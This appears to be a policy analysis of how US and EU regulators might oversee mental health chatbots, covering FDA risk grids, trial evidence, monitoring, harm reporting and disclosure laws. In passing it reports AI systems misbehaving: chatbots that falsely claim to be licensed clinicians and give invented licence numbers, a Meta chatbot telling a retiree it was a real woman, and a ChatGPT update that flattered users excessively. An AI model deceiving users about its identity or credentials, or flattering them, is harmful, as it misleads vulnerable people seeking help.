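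Committee members saw benefits in the prescription version, especially for patients in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to rule out other causes first and to agree on a plan with the patient in case the symptoms got worse. They also suggested a button that would connect the patient to more help with one tap.

The advisory committee asked for stronger evidence than is usual in this field. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), it wanted trials to use better comparison groups than a waiting list and to exclude as few kinds of patient as possible. It also wanted researchers to measure how well patients function in daily life, as well as their scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, and to count how often the chatbot missed a safety problem. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision and proceed in steps.

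The committee would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression, and only if the product performed as well as it did under supervision. It considered independent diagnosis much riskier, and it considered the version for several conditions the riskiest. It wanted products for children and adolescents to be designed for each age group and tested in large trials run by specialists.

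Members recommended monitoring products after release for drift (a gradual change in performance) and signs of overuse. They also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events, and checks that the product stayed within its approved purpose.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted the FDA to make companies open their chatbots to independent researchers, who could simulate crises and see how the chatbots responded. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers had to do the continual testing themselves while the FDA audited the process. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, doubted that anyone, especially an understaffed agency, could properly evaluate a system that kept changing.

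Jacobson's division of labour is probably the most practical, but it lets companies evaluate their own products. The kind of outside access the MIT group wanted would make cheating or honest error easier to find, so the two proposals go well together.

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen worried that once the FDA had authorized a chatbot that works alone, its maker might use the authorization as a legal defense, making it harder for people harmed by the chatbot to get redress. The AMA's conditional ban would lead more companies to seek FDA authorization, so Congress would need to decide whether that authorization limits lawsuits.

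### The risk grid of August 2026

The FDA then published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 (docket FDA-2026-N-7874) and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. In it, the FDA takes no position on whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

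The FDA proposes to place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts. The least independent functions give information, such as a heart disease risk score, without pointing to any action. Others, in order of increasing independence, direct the user to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely alone. The other axis measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

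Innolitics reports some FDA examples that show how the axes work together. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Software that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, even though it takes no action itself. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

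Replies from a mental health chatbot would probably fall on the grid like this:

| Reply or action | Independence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You recorded low mood on five of the last seven days" | Gives information | Usually limited |
| To a suicidal user: "Many people feel like this, and it passes" | Gives information | Severe |
| To a suicidal user: "Call 988 now and don't stay on your own" | Directs an action | Severe |
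| The chatbot contacts emergency services itself | Acts alone | Severe |

The mood-tracking reply is low-risk, and the chatbot that gives it may not count as a medical device. The soothing reply to a suicidal user is no more directive, but it could be disastrous if the user was about to attempt suicide. A company therefore cannot make a chatbot safe just by making it less directive.

The FDA seems to have anticipated some attempts to game the first axis. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive. The agency is also considering whether to treat functions for patients as riskier than those for professionals, because patients are less able to spot mistakes. It would judge long conversations by how they are likely to develop, since a chatbot that starts with general information can end up telling the user what to do.

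The agency would count both the crises a chatbot missed and the times it sent someone for urgent help unnecessarily. A chatbot that sent every sad user to an emergency department would also do harm, and some of those users would probably learn to hide what they felt.

The grid works less well for a chatbot that accepts any message. A mood tracker with a text box may be low-risk by design, but a user will eventually type that they want to die, and the developer cannot assign that person to a different product in advance. Any chatbot that invites distressed people to write freely should probably have to pass the tests for a suicidal user, even if its main purpose is in the lowest-risk part of the grid. The FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, as Covington points out, nor how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

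### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA's approach to testing chatbots before sale draws on how medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test trainees' knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases rather than on every patient the trainees might meet, supervisors watch them at work, and checks continue after they qualify. A chatbot would likewise go through benchmarking, then what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, and then monitoring.

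Benchmarking means testing the finished product on large sets of prepared cases, without patients. The FDA would test the product as users receive it, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the language model inside. Innolitics lists ten areas that the benchmarks might cover. For mental health, the most important are probably recognising danger, staying within the product's purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and admitting uncertainty. Testers would repeat and reword cases, and run long conversations, to see whether the answers held up. They would also compare results across dialects and levels of literacy. A chatbot could also fail by refusing to answer too often.

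If a public benchmark's test cases were in the model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. The FDA mentions this problem, and it wants whoever judges the replies, whether a person or another language model, to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer.

Clinical confirmation would use one or more of five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

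- running the product on records of real patients' past messages;
- "shadow deployment", in which the product works alongside normal care but nobody sees its output;
- conversations with trained actors playing patients;
- clinicians' judgements of how it handled real cases;
- a prospective study, which follows patients as they use the product and may be a randomised trial.

The first two methods, which use old messages and hidden replies, suit a product that reads scans much better than one that conducts therapy. What a patient types next depends on what the chatbot has just told them, so neither method can show how the conversation would have gone. Having actors talk to the chatbot avoids this problem, but only a prospective study can show whether patients' depression improves.

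The FDA suggests that not every product would need such a study. That is reasonable for a chatbot that helps patients prepare for an appointment, but one that claims to treat depression probably does need one. The advisory committee clearly expected trials.

The agency also considers comparing a chatbot's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". According to Digital Health Insights, it is unclear how this standard would fit with legal liability when a patient is harmed. The standard could also be unfair to patients without access to care, since a chatbot slightly worse than the median therapist could still help them, though it would be a poor substitute for someone who has a therapist.

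In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz (2026) thinks the FDA skipped a step by not discussing how to write a specification for software whose outputs vary. A manufacturer derives its pass marks from this specification, which sets out what the product should do. A specification for a blood pressure monitor can state the permitted error in millimetres of mercury, but there is no such unit for how well a chatbot responds to grief.

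### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors the product closely after release. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or tracking measures that would reveal drift. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, although hospitals, clinicians and others might help.

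The consultancy Innolitics strongly favours less testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale examines one version of the model, frozen months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Innolitics would profit from a busier market, but the founder of Woebot gave a similar account of why her company withdrew its app. Abrams took the opposite view at the November meeting and wanted drift analysed before a chatbot reached patients.

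Lenz says the FDA offered this kind of trade in earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority, while the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes. If she is right, the AMA needs Congress most for monitoring.

Whether monitoring can make up for less testing before release depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot starts giving wrong doses, a clinician who reads a sample of conversations can see it. Suicide is much harder to monitor, because the company's records look the same whether a user stopped writing because they died, felt better or got bored. Reviewers could catch a bad reply without ever learning its consequences. Where the danger is greatest, then, monitoring is a weak replacement for evidence gathered before release, when researchers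 can follow each participant and find out what happened.

Monitoring also conflicts with another of the AMA's requests. Clinicians can review only conversations that the company has kept, and the AMA wants companies to limit the sensitive data they keep and let users delete it. A law could let companies keep a small, secure sample of conversations for safety reviews, but Congress would have to write that exception into it.

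### When the model changes

A chatbot's answers can change when the company rewrites its hidden instructions, retrains the model, or changes the safeguards or the documents the chatbot consults. Even a large developer can misjudge the effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter users excessively. OpenAI's tests before release had failed to prevent this.

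Small companies have less control because many rent a model from a larger one. The supplier may replace that model without the company knowing, and the company's test results would then no longer describe its current product. The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reports that the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. A contract could require the supplier to give notice, or to keep the old version available while the company tests the new one. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a fixed set of tests every night.

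The FDA already has a tool for expected changes, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the product, the company can make those changes without applying again. For a depression chatbot, a plan might allow a newer language model if it missed no more simulated crises than the old one. The plan could not sensibly cover a model with abilities that nobody foresaw when the company wrote it.

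The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could then cite the file in their own applications. The agency acknowledges that developers have little incentive to take part. A company that earns most of its money from general-purpose chatbots may see no reason to help a small customer through FDA review.

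### The AMA's response and other comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA announced its own position in October 2026, calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Its April letters had set out the same principle, but this time the AMA was addressing the FDA, which would apply it. The principle is also close to what the FDA had already proposed.

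*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them. Doctors have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but the argument is hard to dispute for a chatbot that someone uses at home without a doctor, because only the maker could have tested it.

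Industry groups accepted the idea of proportionate review but resisted new duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes, with refinements, but insists that the framework should not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device. The trade association AdvaMed opposed universal rules for monitoring AI devices in comments to the FDA reported by MedTech Dive, arguing that existing quality requirements already provide "robust mechanisms". Those requirements do not cover general-purpose chatbots that the law does not treat as devices, and the Chamber's position would keep such chatbots outside the framework too.

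### What the Therabot trial found

All of this testing assumes that a chatbot can work as a treatment. The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can do so comes from Jacobson's group at Dartmouth. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot in 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot, put the other 104 on a waiting list, and measured symptoms after four and eight weeks.

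After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, respectively. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

The paper reports these differences as effect sizes, which express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The published effect sizes are 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. A simpler calculation for depression, dividing the 3.5-point gap in scores at four weeks by the standard deviation of individual changes (about 6.1), gives an effect of just under 0.6, which is medium but still a worthwhile improvement.

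Jacobson told the advisory committee that his team monitored all messages in the Therabot trial in near real time and stepped in when necessary, while a separate classifier checked for signs of crisis. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot, such as medical advice. Because the trial tested Therabot under close human supervision, it cannot show how the chatbot would have performed without it, which is how most people use chatbots.

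The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare harms. Even if none of the 106 users had been seriously harmed, the true rate could still have been almost 3%, by the same rule of thumb as before. A product with a million users could seriously harm thousands of people at a rate far too low for this trial to detect.

### What a waiting list can show

Depression often improves without treatment, and people tend to join trials when they feel at their worst. Comparing Therabot users with people on a waiting list accounts for both, because those waiting also have time to recover. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited Therabot with the full 6.1-point drop in depression scores, even though scores on the waiting list fell by 2.6 points.

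The advisory committee had good reason to ask for stronger comparisons than a waiting list, which cannot show which part of the experience helped. Therabot users received a new tool, regular attention and a reason to expect improvement, while the comparison group knew they were waiting. Some people on a waiting list may put off other efforts to get better, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is. This design also cannot show that a chatbot is better than a self-help book, a diary or a human therapist.

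In Woebot's first trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 young adults either Woebot or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell more in the Woebot group, with an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety fell in both groups, and Woebot did no better than the book. The trial was short and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot, but the anxiety result is a useful warning, because the chatbot might have appeared to reduce anxiety if it had been compared with a waiting list.

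Pooled results vary with which trials researchers include. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined 15 randomised trials of conversational agents and found effect sizes of 0.64 for depression and 0.70 for distress, but no clear effect on general well-being. Zhong, Luo and Zhang (2024) combined 18 trials with 3,477 participants and found smaller benefits, of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, and no substantial effect three months later. Most of the chatbots in these older trials followed scripts or chose from prepared replies, so the results are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

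The advisory committee heard conflicting summaries of the evidence at the same meeting. Jacobson described strong improvements with Therabot, while Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Both positions are defensible, because one supervised trial against a waiting list is a good reason to run a larger trial but weak support for letting a product treat depression unsupervised.

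Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which assesses digital health products, gave the committee more encouraging evidence about digital tools in general. Her institute found that self-guided tools work for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who are not receiving treatment. The psychiatrist John Torous objected that many of the underlying studies used waiting lists or other inactive controls, and Pearson agreed that the concern was valid. Her finding still supports the argument from access, because people without other care had the most to gain.

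### Whether the results apply to general-purpose chatbots

Jacobson's account of developing Therabot gives reason for caution. His team first trained models on messages from peer-support forums, then on psychotherapy transcripts, but both attempts produced unsafe or ineffective replies. Therabot worked only after experts wrote training conversations by hand, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. A general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, learns from a vast mixture of text, follows no treatment plan unless the user asks for one, and has no research team reading its messages.

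Today's general-purpose models are much more capable than anything available when the Therabot trial began. One of them might give better advice than Therabot did, particularly to someone with a mild problem and a clear question. However, nobody can calculate how good a course of treatment will be from the quality of a conversation.

A trial could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign people with mild depression to a purpose-built chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or a good self-help programme, and follow them for at least six months. They would need to record which version of each model participants used. They would also need to protect participants without correcting the chatbots so often that the results reflected the staff's work rather than the chatbots'. The trial would need far more than 210 people, because the differences between three active treatments are likely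 to be smaller than the difference between treatment and a waiting list.

A trial's result might be out of date by the time it appeared. Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical, so regulators would need benchmarks to judge whether the new version resembled the old one closely enough for the result to apply. But researchers would first have to show that patients have better outcomes, such as less depression, when they use chatbots with higher benchmark scores.

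### Reporting harm

The FDA's existing system for reports of harm depends on whether a product is a medical device. A device manufacturer must report a death or serious injury to the agency within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to it. The same rule applies to malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act quickly to prevent a substantial danger to the public.

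Hospitals and nursing homes must also report deaths and serious injuries connected with devices. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily through a system called MedWatch. The FDA puts device reports in a public database, where researchers and journalists can look for patterns.

Suppose the FDA had authorised a chatbot to treat depression, and a user attempted suicide after it told him to stop his medication. If his sister wrote to the company, it would have to investigate and very probably report the event. If he had used a general-purpose chatbot that was not a medical device, the developer could investigate privately and change the model without telling any regulator. His sister could complain to the FTC or the FDA, go to a newspaper or sue, but the FDA could not use its device rules to make the developer investigate.

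Other federal systems do not fill the gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission collects reports about dangerous household goods, but its governing law covers physical articles such as toys and heaters, and a chatbot on its own probably would not count. Volunteers maintain public databases of AI incidents, but these rely heavily on news coverage, so they are likely to contain the most dramatic cases and miss people whose depression slowly got worse.

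The AMA's request would therefore make the biggest difference for products outside the device rules, if Congress applied it to them. But copying those rules word for word would work badly. They define a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or requires medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A suicide attempt would often qualify, but months of worsening depression might not. A law for chatbots could name suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies, and require regular statistics on less severe problems.

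Reports would not prove that a chatbot had caused the harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide may already have been in danger, and a popular product will attract more reports than an obscure one even if the popular product is safer. To calculate the rate of reported harm, a regulator would need to know how many people used the chatbot for mental health. Only the companies could estimate that number, so the duty to report would have to cover it.

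## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Companies and regulators handle review and monitoring, but disclosure rules rely on users to be more careful once they know they are talking to a machine. According to Henry, the AMA wants chatbots to make clear that they are machines and to disclose whether any human oversees them. It also wants Congress to bar chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians or claiming to provide the same services.

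The AMA groups these requests under transparency, but some would probably help users much more than others. Almost everyone who opens ChatGPT or Replika already knows it is software, but few users can know whether anybody reads what they type. Someone who believes a chatbot is a licensed psychologist may follow its advice for that reason alone.

### When a notice appears and what it contains

The simplest rule is to require a notice at the start of the first conversation. People tend to click past such notices, so a law might also require a label that stays on the screen, or reminders that interrupt the conversation. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) reports that in New York, a companion chatbot must repeat at least once every three hours that it is not a person. If the three hours restart with each conversation, someone who confides in a chatbot for 40 minutes every night will never see the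 reminder.

New York's reminder must also say that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which goes well beyond identifying the product as software. A lonely user could easily take this as "nobody here cares about you". A notice could instead describe practical limits that users might not know about, for example that the chatbot may miss an emergency and cannot check on them tomorrow.

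A law could also require a chatbot to answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is human. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 Reuters report about a cognitively impaired retiree who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot in New York. The chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman, even though Meta had put a notice about AI in the chat. Under such a rule, it would have told him the truth when he was in doubt. The rule would also interrupt far fewer people than timed reminders. Role-play would make it harder to apply, because a user may ask the question as part of a story, and the chatbot would have to distinguish this from a sincere question.

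Whether a human oversees the chatbot is arguably the most valuable disclosure the AMA requested, and it has attracted the least attention. It is hard to disclose clearly because "oversight" can describe very different practices. In the Therabot trial, staff read messages in near real time. Another company might have an employee look at a few hundred old conversations a month, or have software alert someone when a message mentions suicide. All three could truthfully advertise human oversight, and a user might conclude from any of them that somebody would step in during a crisis. A useful notice would therefore have to specify who reads the messages, how soon, and what they can do. A blunt notice such as "Nobody is reading this conversation" could persuade a suicidal person to call someone.

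### What the FTC can already do

Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC enforces the ban. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or sick people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

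The FTC could probably act today against many chatbots that impersonate psychologists, because a false claim to hold a licence fits its test for deception well. It would struggle to use the same power to require all chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Silence on that point is hard to call deceptive when the product is called an AI chatbot and the user downloaded it for that reason.

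The closest precedent is the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which advertised its legal chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its work. In January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 for a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

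That last condition is better than the AMA's flat ban on claims of equivalence. Courts give truthful advertising some protection under the First Amendment, so the ban might not survive a legal challenge.

In a letter dated 20 December 2024, the American Psychological Association urged the FTC to use these powers. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, made the case again to an FTC panel early in 2025. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports his warning that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists reinforced users' thinking when they should have challenged it, and could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. He cited court cases about two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, died by suicide. Evans also objected to the chatbots' algorithms, which an honest label would not change. He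 told *The New York Times* that they were "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do", according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’*.

In June 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups filed the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) with the FTC and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. The complaint accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of promoting chatbots that posed as mental health professionals. That September the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies to supply information, but the inquiry focused on children and teenagers.

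A new statute could make three practical differences. First, it could make clear that a company is responsible for false claims its chatbot invents as well as those in its marketing. DoNotPay made the claims in that case in its own marketing, whereas a language model may generate a licence number that nobody at the company wrote or approved. Second, it could allow fines for a first offence. The FTC generally cannot impose fines for deception unless the company has broken an existing rule or order, and refunds are no substitute when the chatbot was free. Third, it could let states and injured users sue, so that enforcement would not depend on one agency's priorities.

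Those priorities can change. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which AI developers would probably be deceiving users if they steered a model's answers towards goals that users did not expect without clearly disclosing it. Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), argues that this would punish editorial choices that the First Amendment protects, and that the FTC identified no deceived consumer. But he approves of the DoNotPay case, so even a critic who wants the agency to stay away from what chatbots say can accept a rule against false claims to match a professional.

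### The CHATBOT Act

H.R. 7985, the CHATBOT Act (2026), would give the FTC much of this authority. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced it on 18 March 2026, about a month before the AMA's letters. The American Psychological Association endorsed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. Other bills, including H.R. 7757 and the SAFE Bots Act, combine similar rules with protections for minors.

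The bill would apply to any company or individual that deploys a chatbot. Neither advertising nor the chatbot's output could imply to a reasonable user that the chatbot holds a licence it does not have, or that a licensed human provided or checked its answers. Breaking this rule would count as breaking an FTC regulation, so offenders could be fined for a first offence. States and injured users could also sue for their actual losses or up to $5,000 per violation, whichever was greater. A court could triple a user's award if the company acted knowingly. Stricter state laws would stay in force.

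The bill joins the two prohibitions with "and", so on a literal reading a company breaks the law only if the same output does both things. If a chatbot called itself "an AI with a psychologist's licence", it would falsely claim a licence without claiming that a human was involved, so the company might not be breaking the law. The wording is presumably a mistake, since Mullin's office lists the two bans separately in its press release, *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors* (2026). Changing "and" to "or" would fix it.

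The definition of "imply" is a bigger problem. It includes "authoritative and conclusive recommendations, advice, or guidance" that users would expect only from a professional. Telling the woman who cannot sleep that she has depression could therefore count as implying a licence, even if the chatbot had just reminded her that it was an AI. The bill exempts general information, but that line is as hard to draw here as in the AMA's ban on diagnosis. The threat of damages would give companies another reason to make their chatbots refuse.

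The bill also does not exempt products that the FDA has authorised. A developer could spend years proving that its chatbot treats depression safely, win FDA authorisation, and still be sued because the chatbot gave conclusive advice without a state licence. The AMA probably wants a conditional ban, but this would make the ban nearly absolute. Congress could avoid this by limiting "imply" to claims about credentials, experience and human involvement.

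### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a general disclosure rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of its AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI by the time of their first interaction. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the rule covers companion chatbots. The EU postponed some related duties on marking AI-generated content, but not this one. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

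Under guidelines the European Commission published on 20 July 2026, a notice in the terms and conditions, a banner stating that a website uses AI, or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, reports that a plain-language notice at the start of a session or a persistent badge would be acceptable. The guidelines also exclude simple rule-based automation, so some older scripted chatbots might need no notice.

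Providers need not tell people that they are talking to a machine if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the example of a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts. Regulators are supposed to read this exception narrowly, and it is not enough that people generally know chatbots exist. The maker of a companion chatbot with a human name and face would be unwise to rely on the exception.

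The American and European approaches barely overlap:

| The AMA's request | FTC's existing power | H.R. 7985 | Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is talking to a machine | Only if silence would mislead | No duty | Required, unless obvious |
| Disclose whether a human oversees the chatbot | Only if the company misleads users about it | No duty, but bans false claims that a licensed human gave or checked the answers | No duty |
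| Do not pose as a licensed clinician | Covered, if it would mislead reasonable users | Banned | Not covered |
| Do not claim a clinician's capabilities | Banned without evidence | Banned if the claim implies a licence | Not covered |

### Whether reminders protect anyone

In an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that regularly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may fail or do harm. The paper appeared online in February 2026 and in the journal's March issue. UW-Milwaukee summarises it in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

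Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know that the chatbots are not human and become attached anyway. This casts doubt on lawmakers' assumption that people will become less attached if they remember that they are talking to a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, recalled that his secretary had watched him build the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

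Laestadius and Campos-Castillo go further and suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because chatbots are not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. This argument is plausible but speculative. If users already know that they are talking to software, one more reminder seems unlikely to make them confide much more.

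The argument about distress is more convincing. The researchers describe a "bittersweet paradox", in which users take comfort in a chatbot but are sad that it is not a person. A reminder can hurt even when it tells people nothing new, as when a widow receives a letter addressed to her dead husband. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, found the same kind of sadness. One participant wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", explaining that it felt like having no one else. The study did not test reminders, though, and this participant may have been sad mainly about being alone.

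Most alarmingly, the researchers suggest that a reminder could lead a vulnerable user to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died and whose final message expressed that wish. One message cannot show that a reminder would cause a death, or how often it might, but it is a good reason not to send automatic reminders to someone in crisis.

An opinion article in Undark (2025) takes the opposite view and calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations that the user is talking to an AI system with clear limits. The two positions are partly compatible, because Laestadius limits her criticism to reminders for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". A reminder could still help someone who is confused or has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious, but reminders on a fixed timer don't distinguish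 between the two kinds of user.

### What an experiment found about trust

*CompanionSim* (2026) is an experiment on how people in the United States respond to simulated chatbots that behave in different ways. The researchers asked participants how likeable and human the chatbots seemed and how much they trusted them. They separated cognitive trust, roughly confidence in a chatbot's competence, from affective trust, which is more like an emotional bond. When a chatbot stated that it was an AI, people liked it less and had less cognitive trust in it. The study reports no similar drop in affective trust or in how human the chatbot seemed.

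If that result holds for real users, a disclaimer makes people doubt the advice but leaves the emotional bond mostly intact. It would then help protect users from bad medical advice but do almost nothing about emotional dependence, which New York's reminder is meant to address. Lower trust can also be harmful, because a user who doubts everything a chatbot writes may ignore its suggestion to call a crisis line.

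The participants judged simulations, not companions they had confided in for months, so the experiment cannot show how a reminder affects an established attachment. Frequent AI users gave higher ratings for both affective trust (a regression coefficient of 0.45) and cognitive trust (0.51). Using AI may build trust, or trusting people may use AI more. Either way, the people who would see the most reminders may be the hardest to influence.

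Users may stop noticing warnings that they are talking to a machine. In a blog post, ethicists at the Uehiro Oxford Institute doubt that a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" can overcome people's tendency to treat a fluent speaker as a person. They suspect that better-designed warnings may fail too.

A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning existing users of a companion chatbot to get only an opening notice, reminders at fixed intervals, or reminders that pause when the user is distressed. After several months, researchers could compare the groups' distress, dependence and contact with other people. Until someone runs such a trial, Congress would do better to require a clear opening notice and truthful answers to users who ask whether they are talking to a machine than to copy the three-hour rule.

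### The stronger case against impersonation

A ban on chatbots posing as clinicians would stop companies from giving users a false reason to trust health advice. The doubts about telling users that they are talking to a machine don't apply to this ban, because it would not interrupt conversations or remind lonely people that they are alone.

Some chatbots still claim to be licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test in which the news organisation Spotlight PA chose or created doctor characters on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when the reporter asked. The state had sued Character.AI over similar output the month before. In 2025, 404 Media found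 chatbots made with Meta's AI Studio doing the same, and four senators urged Meta to curb the "blatant deception".

Companies can answer that the reporter asked for a fictional doctor and got one. That is a fair defence of playing a doctor in a story, but a poor one for giving a licence number, which patients use to check a real person's credentials. The test does not show how many users believe such claims, but a company loses nothing of value if its chatbot breaks character to answer a question about its credentials truthfully.

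The AMA has since extended its campaign to the use of the title "doctor" for AI. In a later press release, headed "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor", it distinguishes between AI, as a tool that supports health care, and the practice of medicine. Physicians have a professional interest in guarding the title, but "Dr" before a chatbot's name does suggest a qualification, and a small disclaimer underneath may not undo that impression. Removing the title would not improve the advice, though, because the same model could give a suicidal user the same bad reply under a name like Luna.

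## Recognising suicidal users and referring them to help

The AMA wrote its proposed crisis rule to prevent replies like that one. Henry reports that all chatbots would have to "reliably identify" users at risk and immediately refer them to a suicide prevention hotline, medical care or both. In June, Whyte also called for "clear pathways to human care". California already requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for such cases.

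Read literally, "all chatbots" includes a bank's customer service assistant. Displaying a hotline number costs almost nothing, so this scope is less excessive than it sounds. Referring users "reliably" costs more, because a company can refer only the users it recognises as suicidal.

### Signals in one message and across many

A plain statement such as "I want to end it" is the easiest signal to recognise, but many people are less direct. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a research review written on behalf of Crisis Text Line, which counsels people in crisis by text message, describes a study of these less direct messages. Each paired bad news, such as a lost job, with a factual question that looks harmless unless the reader connects it to suicide. Chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time.

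Some people disclose suicidal thoughts gradually. Someone may begin with insomnia and loneliness, then say their family would be better off without them, and only an hour later write something like a goodbye. No early message justifies an alarm by itself, so the chatbot has to assess the messages together. It also has to account for people who partly retract what they said in the next line because they are ashamed or afraid of the consequences of answering honestly.

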